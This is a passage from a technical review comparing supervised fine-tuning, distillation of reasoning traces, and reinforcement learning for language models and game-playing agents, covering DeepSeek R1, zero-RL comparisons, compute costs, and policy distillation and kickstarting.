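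Before RL, all the checkpoints could solve roughly the same problems within 64 attempts, so the extra SFT hadn't removed solutions from the model's reach, but it had lowered the entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. Aphale and Liu argue that the narrower model ends up with too little contrast between its attempts to learn from. With groups of eight, every attempt fails in more than half the groups once the success rate drops below 8.3%, since (1 − 0.083)⁸ is about one half. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned model fell to 2%, where about 85% of groups contain no success and give no learning signal. This explains why the model stayed stuck better than why its success rate fell, because it had started well above 8.3%.

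In a more thorough test at the end of the experiment, every Qwen model had a lower pass@10 than before reinforcement learning. The score fell from 66.3% to 59.7% for the model with a single epoch of SFT and from 70.0% to 55.3% for the model with 5.8 epochs, so the comparison is between a mild decline and a steep one. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which began with a success rate of 35% or more, extra SFT did no harm and reinforcement learning slightly improved every checkpoint. Too much copying may mainly harm models that rarely succeed, which are also the ones that most need a cold start.

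Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a more extreme comparison in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs, whereas DeepSeek had used 2 or 3. The longer training cut the entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and raised the average score slightly, from 9.1 to 10.0. After reinforcement learning, however, the model fine-tuned for 2 epochs scored 17.0 and the one fine-tuned for 32 scored 14.9.

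They then repaired the overtrained model by moving its weights halfway back to those of the base model and completely resetting a small share of its neurons. This cut its score to 5.4, the lowest of all, but after reinforcement learning it reached 17.5, the highest. Although the lead over 17.0 is small, a checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning was clearly a poor guide to its score afterward.

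The results for agents were less clear. On simulated customer-service tasks, heavy SFT led to a lower final score in the retail setting (70.3 against 78.3) but a higher one in the airline setting (19.9 against 16.1). Liu and colleagues describe both as losses, although their own figures show a gain in the airline setting.

Other work supports the same conclusion, mostly in less detail. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, varied the number of SFT examples and epochs and found that better scores after SFT do not necessarily lead to better scores after reinforcement learning. According to Aphale and Liu's summary, that study covered hundreds of models, and more than two epochs of SFT made the final results worse. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless engineering problems did noticeably worse after reinforcement learning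 when it started from the last SFT checkpoint instead of an earlier one.

Too little SFT can also fail. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Only the run from epoch 8 avoided collapse, although epoch 16 had the higher single-attempt score. Variety is only part of the explanation. The token probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software differed about five times as much after 16 epochs as after 8, so the model was learning from distorted data.

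The source of the traces also matters. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), a single epoch on trajectories close to what the model would have written prepared search agents for stable reinforcement learning, while trajectories from a 72-billion-parameter model could still destabilise it. The stable models had entropies between 0.12 and 0.28. Every checkpoint in Aphale and Liu's Qwen experiment falls in that range, including the one that collapsed. The two groups probably measured entropy differently, but nobody can yet use it to determine how much SFT is safe.

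Narrowing hurts most on hard problems, where the rare successes tend to be unusual attempts. *POPE* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a model on correct solutions before reinforcement learning. The model's entropy collapsed, and it solved fewer hard problems than a model that was given only the opening of a known solution and continued by itself. Giving the model an opening resembles Salimans and Chen's method of starting an agent partway through a demonstration. *E3-TIR* (2026) likewise found that a fine-tuned model started strong and then stagnated, and that its attempts fell into fewer clusters than those of a model trained by zero-RL.

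The best amount of SFT therefore depends on whether reinforcement learning will follow. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that a model trained only by imitation needs many epochs, while an early checkpoint is a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

### The argument for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues more radically that human examples are the wrong foundation for a system meant to surpass people. High-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out, they argue, and it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that imitates human reasoning also inherits its mistakes. If it had learned from people a few thousand years ago, it would explain the world through spirits, and it could find out that it was wrong only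 by acting and seeing what happened.

Sutton went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the same year. He argued that predicting what a person would say involves no goal, so nothing makes one action right and another wrong. He therefore doubted that imitation gives a model real knowledge for later experience to build on. He granted that starting from human knowledge could be harmless in principle, but thought that in practice researchers get locked into that approach.

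The best evidence for this view is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). It started from random play and learned only by playing itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in expert human games and gave it the same kind of search. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training, despite remaining worse at predicting professionals' moves. This is direct evidence that a player can be better at imitating people and still be worse at Go.

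A later match was a closer test of a cold start. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had started with human games and then trained by much the same algorithm, but it also used hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not explain the gap.

Go is unusually well suited to an agent that starts from nothing, because one side wins every game, however badly both play. AlphaGo Zero therefore had a reward to learn from after its first game, while the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had to wait for theirs. Before each move, a search looked ahead through possible continuations, and the network was trained to match the move that the search favored. This gave every move its own target, so the network didn't have to work out credit from results alone.

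AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's leading example from mathematics, began by copying about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error. This fits the idea of a cold start quite well. Silver and Sutton's argument is much stronger as a claim about how far copying can take an agent than as a claim about where the agent should begin.

### What R1-Zero had already copied

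Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, a concern similar to Silver and Sutton's. Treating R1-Zero as the AlphaGo Zero of language models is misleading, though people often do so for this reason.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from a random network, R1-Zero started from V3-Base, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text by the same next-token prediction that SFT uses. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average, whereas V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's training text contained a large amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, and that this is why it could produce plausible solutions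 for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1-Zero may have learned partly from the output of other language models before its reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books for pretraining and says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B to test whether outcome training depended on copied traces from a reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the base model was trained, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6%.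 Outcome training evidently didn't need the copied traces to work. The test doesn't show how much the result depended on human mathematics, because the base model had already learned to imitate a lot of it.

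## Distilled reasoning traces against direct reinforcement learning in small models

R1-Zero learned to reason from outcomes partly because its base model was very large and already capable. Most developers work with much smaller models, and many have concluded that these models need no outcome training of their own. They think a small model ends up better if it learns from a larger model's reasoning traces by ordinary SFT than if it practises on problems itself. The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek, which tried both methods on the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

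### DeepSeek's comparison

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with GRPO for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions. The batches were the same size as R1-Zero's, so the model made more than five million attempts. They also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base, without any reinforcement learning, on the 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports these scores, in percent:

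| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on R1's data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

MATH-500 contains competition problems easier than AIME's, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. The distilled model scored higher than the model trained directly with reinforcement learning on all four tests. Its lead was 25.6 points on AIME and 2.7 on MATH-500, where both models scored near the maximum. On AIME, a single answer from the distilled model was also more reliable than a majority vote over 64 answers from the other model; the vote scored 60.0.

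In DeepSeek's failed early runs at 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, without becoming more accurate. Substantial gains appeared only at 32 billion parameters and above. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME, which shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough if the base model has had specialised mathematical training.

Small models still scored higher when they were distilled from R1 than when they were trained directly with reinforcement learning. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Both started from the newer Qwen2.5-Math models, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

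### How few traces a student needs

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, got a similar result from far less data. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 answer each one once, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the answers for five epochs, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained from the same base by zero-RL: DAPO-32B, ORZ-32B and SimpleRL-32B.

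| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 70.1 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 48.4 | 89.2 |
| ORZ-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 | 57.7 | 90.7 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 48.7 | 68.0 |
| Student of R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 93.8 |

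Each competition has only 30 problems, so the student's lead over DAPO-32B on AIME 2024 is about three problems. But the student also leads on every other test, and by more on the 2025 competitions. Those took place after R1's release, so R1 can't have passed on memorised answers to them.

DAPO-32B scores lower on MATH-500 than the base model. All of DAPO-32B's training problems had whole-number answers, and Hu and colleagues found that it sometimes worked out the correct fraction and then gave an integer. This is a fault in one reward setup and is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

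The student's answers were also much longer, averaging about 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 7,900 for DAPO-32B and 1,200 for SimpleRL-32B. Some of its advantage therefore probably comes from doing more computation per question. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, because ORZ-32B wrote longer answers than DAPO-32B on that test and scored lower.

Two earlier projects, s1 and LIMO, had suggested that about 1,000 carefully chosen traces could make a model much better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues point out that both started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which had probably already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the gains couldn't be attributed to the traces alone. They therefore used the base model instead.

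Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *NaturalThoughts* on a smaller student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used traces from several collections, including OpenThoughts3, a large public one, and NaturalThoughts, their own set of R1 traces on questions from many subjects.

| Traces used for fine-tuning | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 29.0 |
| LIMO, 817 | 56.5 | 34.0 |
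| s1, 1,000 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| NaturalThoughts, 1,000 at random | 57.8 | 37.1 |
| OpenThoughts3, 10,000 | 72.3 | 33.9 |
| OpenThoughts3, 100,000 | 82.2 | 37.8 |
| NaturalThoughts, 500,000 at random | 72.3 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek's data, 800,000 | 89.1 | 46.3 |

A thousand random traces did about as well as the hand-picked sets, and larger collections did much better. The kind of question also mattered. The student trained on 500,000 NaturalThoughts traces only matched the one trained on 10,000 OpenThoughts3 traces on MATH-500, but it scored 14 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics results to their questions, most of which don't resemble competition problems.

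The number of traces a student needs also depends on what it can already do. Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model reached 93.8% on MATH-500 with 920 traces, but its base model already scored 70.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model, which started from 49.1%, stayed below 60% with a similar number of traces. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 86.3% with 1,000 traces, and another 99,000 added only 2.2 points.

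### Whether the comparison was fair to reinforcement learning

In all these experiments, the distilled student trained on R1's reasoning traces, while the other models had only a checker. R1 is about 21 times the size of the student, and it learned much of its reasoning from outcomes. The comparison therefore shows that access to R1 improves a small model more than several million attempts of its own, but not that a small model could do without outcome training if no teacher had been trained on outcomes first.

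A shortage of early successes doesn't seem to explain why the 32-billion-parameter model gained less from reinforcement learning than R1-Zero did. Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B solved 16.8% of AIME 2024 problems in Hu and colleagues' tests, close to the 15.6% that R1-Zero's base model solved. After roughly the same number of training steps, the smaller model reached 47.0% and R1-Zero 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the difference to model capacity. But starting scores depend heavily on the prompt, and Qwen2.5-32B solved only about 5% with two other prompt formats.

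The training recipe also makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues tested three zero-RL models with the same base, and their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 27.3 to 50.6, a spread almost as wide as the gap in DeepSeek's comparison. When Hu and colleagues repeated the test at the sampling temperature DeepSeek used, DAPO-32B scored 51.3, about four points more than DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run. A better recipe can close part of the gap on AIME, but the student trained on 920 traces still scored eight points higher than DAPO-32B, and DeepSeek's student scored 21 points higher.

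The French company Mistral found a much smaller gap with a different teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) cites Mistral's comparison of two versions of a 24-billion-parameter model. The version that copied traces from Mistral's larger reasoning model averaged 60.7 across the tests, and the version trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.9. The corresponding averages for DeepSeek's two models are 71.6 and 58.5. The sets of tests differ, but Mistral's gap of less than two points is weak evidence that copying is generally better.

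Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of the two methods in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They applied both methods to the same base models, using the same questions, and tested several model families. DeepSeek and Hu and colleagues had both compared the methods only on Qwen models, some of which improve under reinforcement learning in ways that other models don't. For nearly all students, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The students were tested on three sets of school and competition mathematics.

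Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A likely explanation for this reversal is the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model with much less to pass on than R1. An unusually good recipe can't explain it, because Javaheri and colleagues used the training framework behind SimpleRL-32B, the weakest zero-RL model on AIME in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The tests were also easier than AIME, and on MATH-500 even SimpleRL-32B came within five points of R1's student.

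For models of up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers also tried copying followed by reinforcement learning, which was more accurate than either method alone. They suggest that copying gives the model a wider range of solutions, which reinforcement learning then makes more reliable.

DeepSeek skipped this second step for its own distilled models because it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself, though it expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially. Hu and colleagues also expect a distilled model to be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a base model. So even with a good teacher, developers of small models probably shouldn't stop at distillation if they can afford more training.

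### Sharing the cost of the teacher

Distillation appears to take far less compute than zero-RL if a trained teacher is already available. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their student on 16 GPUs in less than three hours, or under 48 GPU hours. They estimate that zero-RL on a model of this size typically takes more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, or at least 3,072 GPU hours.

DeepSeek says training R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the later training of R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total leaves out the pretraining of V3-Base and the earlier experiments with smaller models.

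If T is the cost of training the teacher, D the cost of distilling one student, and R the cost of training one student by reinforcement learning, copying is cheaper overall when the number of students n satisfies

T + nD < nR, or n > T / (R − D).

By Hu and colleagues' figures, distillation uses less computing power than direct reinforcement learning only above 147,000 / (3,072 − 48), or about 49 students. DeepSeek released six, so by these figures it would have used less computing power by training each one with reinforcement learning.

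But 3,072 GPU hours would not be enough for a run as long as DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek didn't publish the GPU hours for its 32-billion-parameter run, but R1-Zero's can be used for a rough estimate. R1-Zero trained for a similar number of steps with the same number of answers per step, and it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. If compute rises in proportion to the parameters in use, and the answers were of similar length, the smaller run would have taken around 87,000 GPU hours. Training the teacher and distilling it into two students would then take fewer GPU hours than running reinforcement learning on both students, even if fine-tuning took 10,000 hours per student. The 87,000 figure is probably too high, since R1-Zero's answers were very long towards the end of its training.

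The break-even point could therefore be anywhere from two students to about fifty, depending on how much reinforcement learning each student would otherwise need. The calculation favours reinforcement learning by assuming the resulting models are equally good, although none of the 32-billion-parameter models in these comparisons reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 without a teacher. However, a developer who had to pretrain a huge base model only to use it as a teacher would need many more students to break even. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can now use it as a teacher and pay only for the traces and the fine-tuning.

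### When a larger model is the better purchase

Even with a free teacher, training on reasoning traces takes a lot of compute because they are long. The student also learns to write long answers, so it takes more compute to run. Boizard and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on a larger model trained on short answers without reasoning.

A single teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were then fine-tuned on one set of answers or the other. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long as those without.

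Among models of equal size, the traces usually helped a lot. After fine-tuning on general-purpose data, a 3-billion-parameter model with traces scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model without them (53.6%). But for the same training compute, a larger model without traces was often the better choice. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model without traces performed about as well as a 3-billion-parameter model with them, using a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the same 7-billion-parameter model matched a 1.5-billion-parameter model with traces, using 1.6 times less training compute.

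Traces become more useful as the student grows. Boizard and colleagues conclude that they are worthwhile on open-ended questions from about 7 billion parameters upwards. They are inconsistent about this, because they also say that no model with traces, at any size, matched a model without them that took the same compute to train. The raw scores give some support to the more favourable conclusion. With general-purpose data, the 7-billion-parameter model with traces scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics, nearly 13 points more than the 14-billion-parameter model without them. With mathematics data, it scored 73.6%, about 7 points more than the larger model's 66.3%. In both cases, a developer using the same data without traces would probably have needed a model larger than 14 billion parameters to match it.

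Training on reasoning traces can make very small models worse. After fine-tuning on mathematics data, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 9.2% on open-ended mathematics with traces and 14.5% without them. Small models often followed unproductive lines of reasoning or restated the problem. At every size, wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, so a weak model uses most of its extra computation on questions it gets wrong.

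Developers can train on both short answers and reasoning traces. When Boizard and colleagues used short answers first and traces only for the last quarter of the examples, the students kept most of the benefit of traces with much less training compute.

### Going beyond the teacher

DeepSeek concluded from its comparison that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one is economical and works very well, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored below its teacher, R1, on all four tests.

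Nvidia ran into this limit with a much larger student. LN-Ultra, the largest reasoning model in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), learned from R1's traces. SFT brought it close to R1, and reinforcement learning then took it past R1. Nvidia gave only LN-Ultra this second stage, because resources were limited and in its early experiments smaller models had gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning.

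*Llama-Nemotron* calls the teacher's performance an inherent upper bound for a student that only copies, which is a little too strong, since DeepSeek's Dev3 slightly outscored Dev2. But Dev3 copied only the reasoning from Dev2 that led to correct answers, so outcomes already influenced what it imitated.

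## Policy distillation and kickstarting between reinforcement-learning agents

R1's students learned from written answers, which show only the token R1 chose at each position. A trained agent also rates the actions it doesn't take. In 2015, researchers working on Atari games began to train students on these ratings, and developers of language models now use closely related methods. The game experiments cleanly test whether copying can pass on credit, because the teachers had learned from rewards and some of the students never received any.

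### Soft targets from a teacher's values

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) used a deep Q-network (DQN) as the teacher. A DQN is a Q-learning agent that estimates the value Q(s, a) of every action a available in state s. The researchers recorded each screen as the teacher played, together with the teacher's action values, and trained the student on these recordings by supervised learning.

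A student could simply learn to predict the values, or it could clone the teacher's best action. Rusu and colleagues compared both with a method that turns the values into probabilities,

π_T(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

and then minimises the KL divergence from these probabilities to the student's. They are called *soft targets*, because they spread probability over several actions instead of naming one. The temperature τ sets how sharply they favour the best action. If three actions have values of 5.00, 4.98 and 4.90, a temperature of 1 gives them 35%, 34% and 31%, which tells the student very little. The researchers used 0.01, which gives about 88%, 12% and almost nothing.

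Soft targets can include information that a recording leaves out, so the student can learn which choices matter without working it out from rewards. In the corridor where only the seventh and fifteenth of 20 choices affect the reward, a teacher with accurate values would rate left and right equally at the other 18, so the target there would be 50% each. At the seventh and fifteenth, the target would be practically 100% for the correct side.

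With students of the same size as the teacher, the scores as a percentage of the teacher's were:

| Game | Predicting the values | Cloning the best action | Soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

Predicting the values worked worst because one button press rarely changes future reward much, so the values often lie close together. A student that swapped the values 5.00 and 4.98 would choose the wrong action, yet its squared error would be only 0.0008. Soft targets also beat cloning in all four games, but by a wide margin only in Breakout, so most of the student's gain came from copying in any form.

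### Smaller students and several games at once

Rusu and colleagues then trained smaller students. Across ten games, students with 25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's parameters averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of its score. The smallest student did much worse than its average in some games, reaching only 21% of the teacher's score in Space Invaders. Each student trained on 500 hours of the teacher's play, less than half of what the teacher had needed.

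Small networks trained directly by Q-learning do considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suspect that an agent needs extra capacity while learning, when it has to revise its value estimates quickly after a rare success, but that the finished policy needs much less. This would also help explain why small language models gained more from R1's traces than from their own reinforcement learning. Engineers still use policy distillation for compression. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies the same loss to shrink control policies for mobile networks.

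Distillation can also train one network to play several games. A DQN trained on three games together reached 83.5% of the single-game agents' scores, while a student of the same size, taught by those agents, reached 116.9%. With ten games, joint Q-learning mostly failed to beat chance in early tests, but a student four times the size of one teacher reached 89.3% of the teachers' scores. Rewards vary widely in size between games, which disrupts a network that has to predict all of them, whereas a distilled student learns to match its teachers' action probabilities, which are on the same scale in every game.

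Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, independently developed much the same method and trained a single network on eight games. Its performance stabilized after about 5 million frames per game, compared with up to 50 million for each teacher. They describe it as close to expert level in seven games, but this overstates the results, since its average score was 59% of the teacher's in Crazy Climber and 68% in Space Invaders. It did worst in Seaquest, at 28%. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest teacher played too poorly for a student to reproduce its play. But Rusu and colleagues' students scored well above their own weak Seaquest teacher, so the teacher's low score can't be the whole explanation.

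The Actor-Mimic network could also serve as a starting point for Q-learning on new games. After 3 million frames of Breakout, an agent that started from it scored 216, against 29 for one that started from random weights. In Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any the network had trained on, starting from the network slowed learning.

### Who plays during training

Rusu and colleagues let the teacher play and trained the student on the states the teacher reached. Parisotto and colleagues got better results by letting the student play while the teacher rated the actions in the states the student reached. This approach goes back to DAgger, an older imitation method.

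*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared training on the student's own play with training on recordings of the teacher's play, using 1,000 randomly generated mazes. When the student played, it matched the teacher's performance in about a third as many steps on average. A teacher that nearly always takes the same action in a given state visits only a small part of the maze, so a student that makes a wrong turn has no recorded example to copy. The advantage of student play disappeared as the researchers made the teacher's play more random.

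The mazes were small enough for the student to store a separate policy for every square. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024) tested neural networks on Atari and on Procgen, a set of games whose levels vary. Students a quarter of the teacher's size reached 94% of its Atari score when they played during training and 86% when the teacher played. On unseen Procgen levels, the figures were 78% and 72%. Letting the student play helped less than in the mazes, but it still helped, which is one reason developers now distil language models on text the student has written.

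### Kickstarting

A student trained only to match its teacher has no incentive to do better. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the teacher to ordinary reinforcement learning instead. The student plays, collects rewards, and minimises

L = L_RL + λ · H(π_T, π_S), where H(π_T, π_S) = −Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π_S(a | s).

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and H is the cross-entropy between teacher and student. Minimizing H gives the student the same gradient as minimizing the KL divergence, because the two differ only by the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student. The weight λ sets how strongly the cross-entropy term counts relative to L_RL.

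Suppose the student comes to a fork where the route on the right earns 0.6 and the route on the left earns 1, but the teacher goes right 90% of the time. If the student goes right with probability p, training on both terms changes its preference for the right in proportion to

p(1 − p) · (0.6 − 1) + λ · (0.9 − p).

At the start of training, p is 0.5 and the student can't finish either route, so it has no rewards to compare. With λ at 1, the teacher's term is 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the student learns to go right. It also copies the teacher's skills on the later parts of the routes, until it can finish both.

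Going left now earns more reward, but while λ stays at 1, the two terms balance when p is about 0.85, and the student earns 0.66 on average, barely more than the teacher's 0.64. When λ falls to 0.1 in the middle of training, the terms balance when p is about 0.22, and the average reward rises to 0.91. Once λ reaches zero, the student is free to go left every time.

These weights are illustrative. Schmitt and colleagues adjusted the real ones by *population-based training*, in which many agents train side by side. Every so often, each agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and, if the other is clearly better, copies its network and settings. Small random changes to the settings, including λ, introduce new values to try. Because agents copy settings from those with higher scores, λ tends to fall once imitation stops helping.

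"Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested kickstarting on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks on which human performance counts as 100. A small agent trained from scratch scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames. A much larger student with this agent as its teacher reached roughly the same score after 1 billion frames and 56.9 after 10 billion, while the same large network without a teacher ended at 51.9. The student reached a score of 50 after 5.3 billion frames, compared with 8.1 billion for the network without a teacher. But training the teacher had taken 10 billion frames, so this saves experience only for someone who already has a teacher.

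Specialist teachers, one for each task, helped far more. Their student reached a score of 50 after 0.85 billion frames, 9.6 times fewer than a student without a teacher, and its final score of 73.8 was 42% higher. These figures also leave out the specialists' training. A student trained only to match the specialists' policies, without rewards, fell further and further behind the kickstarted one.

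In a game of laser tag against a single opponent, rewards were so rare that neither the specialist nor the agent trained from scratch learned to play. Another specialist had learned the version with three opponents, where rewards were more frequent, and the student used those skills to master both versions. Its λ for the failed specialist soon dropped to zero. In a maze task, the agent had to remember where the goal was after being moved to a new starting point. The student learned to do this even though the teacher supplied only action probabilities, because it could not predict the teacher's moves without remembering the goal. Remembering the goal therefore reduced the student's loss at the next step, although any reward for it would have come much later.

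Kickstarting has a mathematical weakness because the teacher's term corrects the student's action in each state it visits without accounting for how that action affects which states come later. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed a small example, with a teacher that could distinguish two states the student couldn't, in which combining this term with the rewards made the student's policy cycle forever instead of converging. They fixed this by also penalizing the student for disagreeing with the teacher in the next state, so that earlier actions are discouraged if they lead to disagreement. They note that researchers often hide the problem by reducing the learning rate or stopping early.

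### Weak teachers

Schmitt and colleagues also set λ by hand for the student with the small, weak teacher, either keeping it constant or reducing it steadily to zero over the first 1, 2 or 4 billion frames.

| Weight on the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion | 41.3 | 59.4 |
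| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |

With a constant weight, the student stayed near the teacher's score of 39.7, about 11 points below the agent that never had a teacher. For two other students, the weight fell from 2 to zero over 2 or 4 billion frames. They finished 0.4 and 1.6 points below the agent without a teacher, despite having at least 6 billion frames left to learn from rewards alone. Those gaps may be chance, but the teacher's early help clearly gave no lasting advantage. All the students with a teacher had similar scores after 1 billion frames, so the early score was a poor guide to the final one, as it is for language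 models after a cold start.

Learning from rewards can make up for some of a teacher's faults, even when the weight on imitating the teacher stays constant. Spigler's method adds a KL penalty towards the teacher to PPO. He damaged the teachers by adding random noise to their networks, which cut their scores on four Atari games to 34% of the original. Students that only copied the teacher recovered to 46% at best, and those that also learned from rewards reached 64%. On Procgen, the damaged teachers scored 65%, students that only copied scored 64%, and those that also learned from rewards scored 71%. The Atari results varied a lot between runs. In a separate test with undamaged teachers, larger penalty weights made students learn faster, and smaller ones let them surpass the teacher by more.

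A student can use its teacher's *value function* V(s), which estimates the total future reward from state s, to decide when not to copy. Czarnecki and colleagues scrambled a teacher's preferred action in 25% of states. Students trained only to copy this teacher earned 2 to 4 points in their mazes, and students trained on both copying and rewards earned about 6.5. Students that copied only in states where the teacher's value was higher than their own earned about 7, as much as the original teacher.

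The values can also replace copying altogether. In this version, the student receives

r + V(next state) − V(current state)

at each step, where r is the ordinary reward. Over a whole attempt the values cancel out except for the one at the start, so the best policy stays the same, but feedback comes much sooner. In the 20-choice corridor, a perfect teacher's value is 1 as long as every choice so far has been correct and 0 after a mistake. A wrong seventh choice therefore costs the student a full point on the spot, instead of disappearing into a single failure at the end. A student that remembered each penalty would need at most 20 failed attempts, compared with about a million by random play.

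In a simple corridor with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other, students learned faster by copying a perfect teacher's policy than by using its values as feedback. When the teacher always walked towards the penalty, every method that copied its policy failed, while the student with value-based feedback still learned the task, though slowly.

### Reusing earlier agents

The teacher is often the previous version of the agent. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should routinely build on earlier agents instead of retraining from scratch after every design change. They compare this to work on language, where researchers nearly always start from an existing large model.

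Agarwal and colleagues trained their students with Q-learning, which made it harder to remove the teacher. Kickstarting worked at first, but the student's score dropped once the weight on imitating the teacher reached zero, and DQfD's score collapsed. They suspect that the imitation and Q-learning losses push the student's values toward different targets. Imitation only requires the teacher's action to have the highest value, while Q-learning treats each value as a prediction of reward.

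Their own method, QDagger, first trains the student on the teacher's recorded play, using both losses. It then continues on the student's own play with a weight of

λ = max(1 − student's score / teacher's score, 0),

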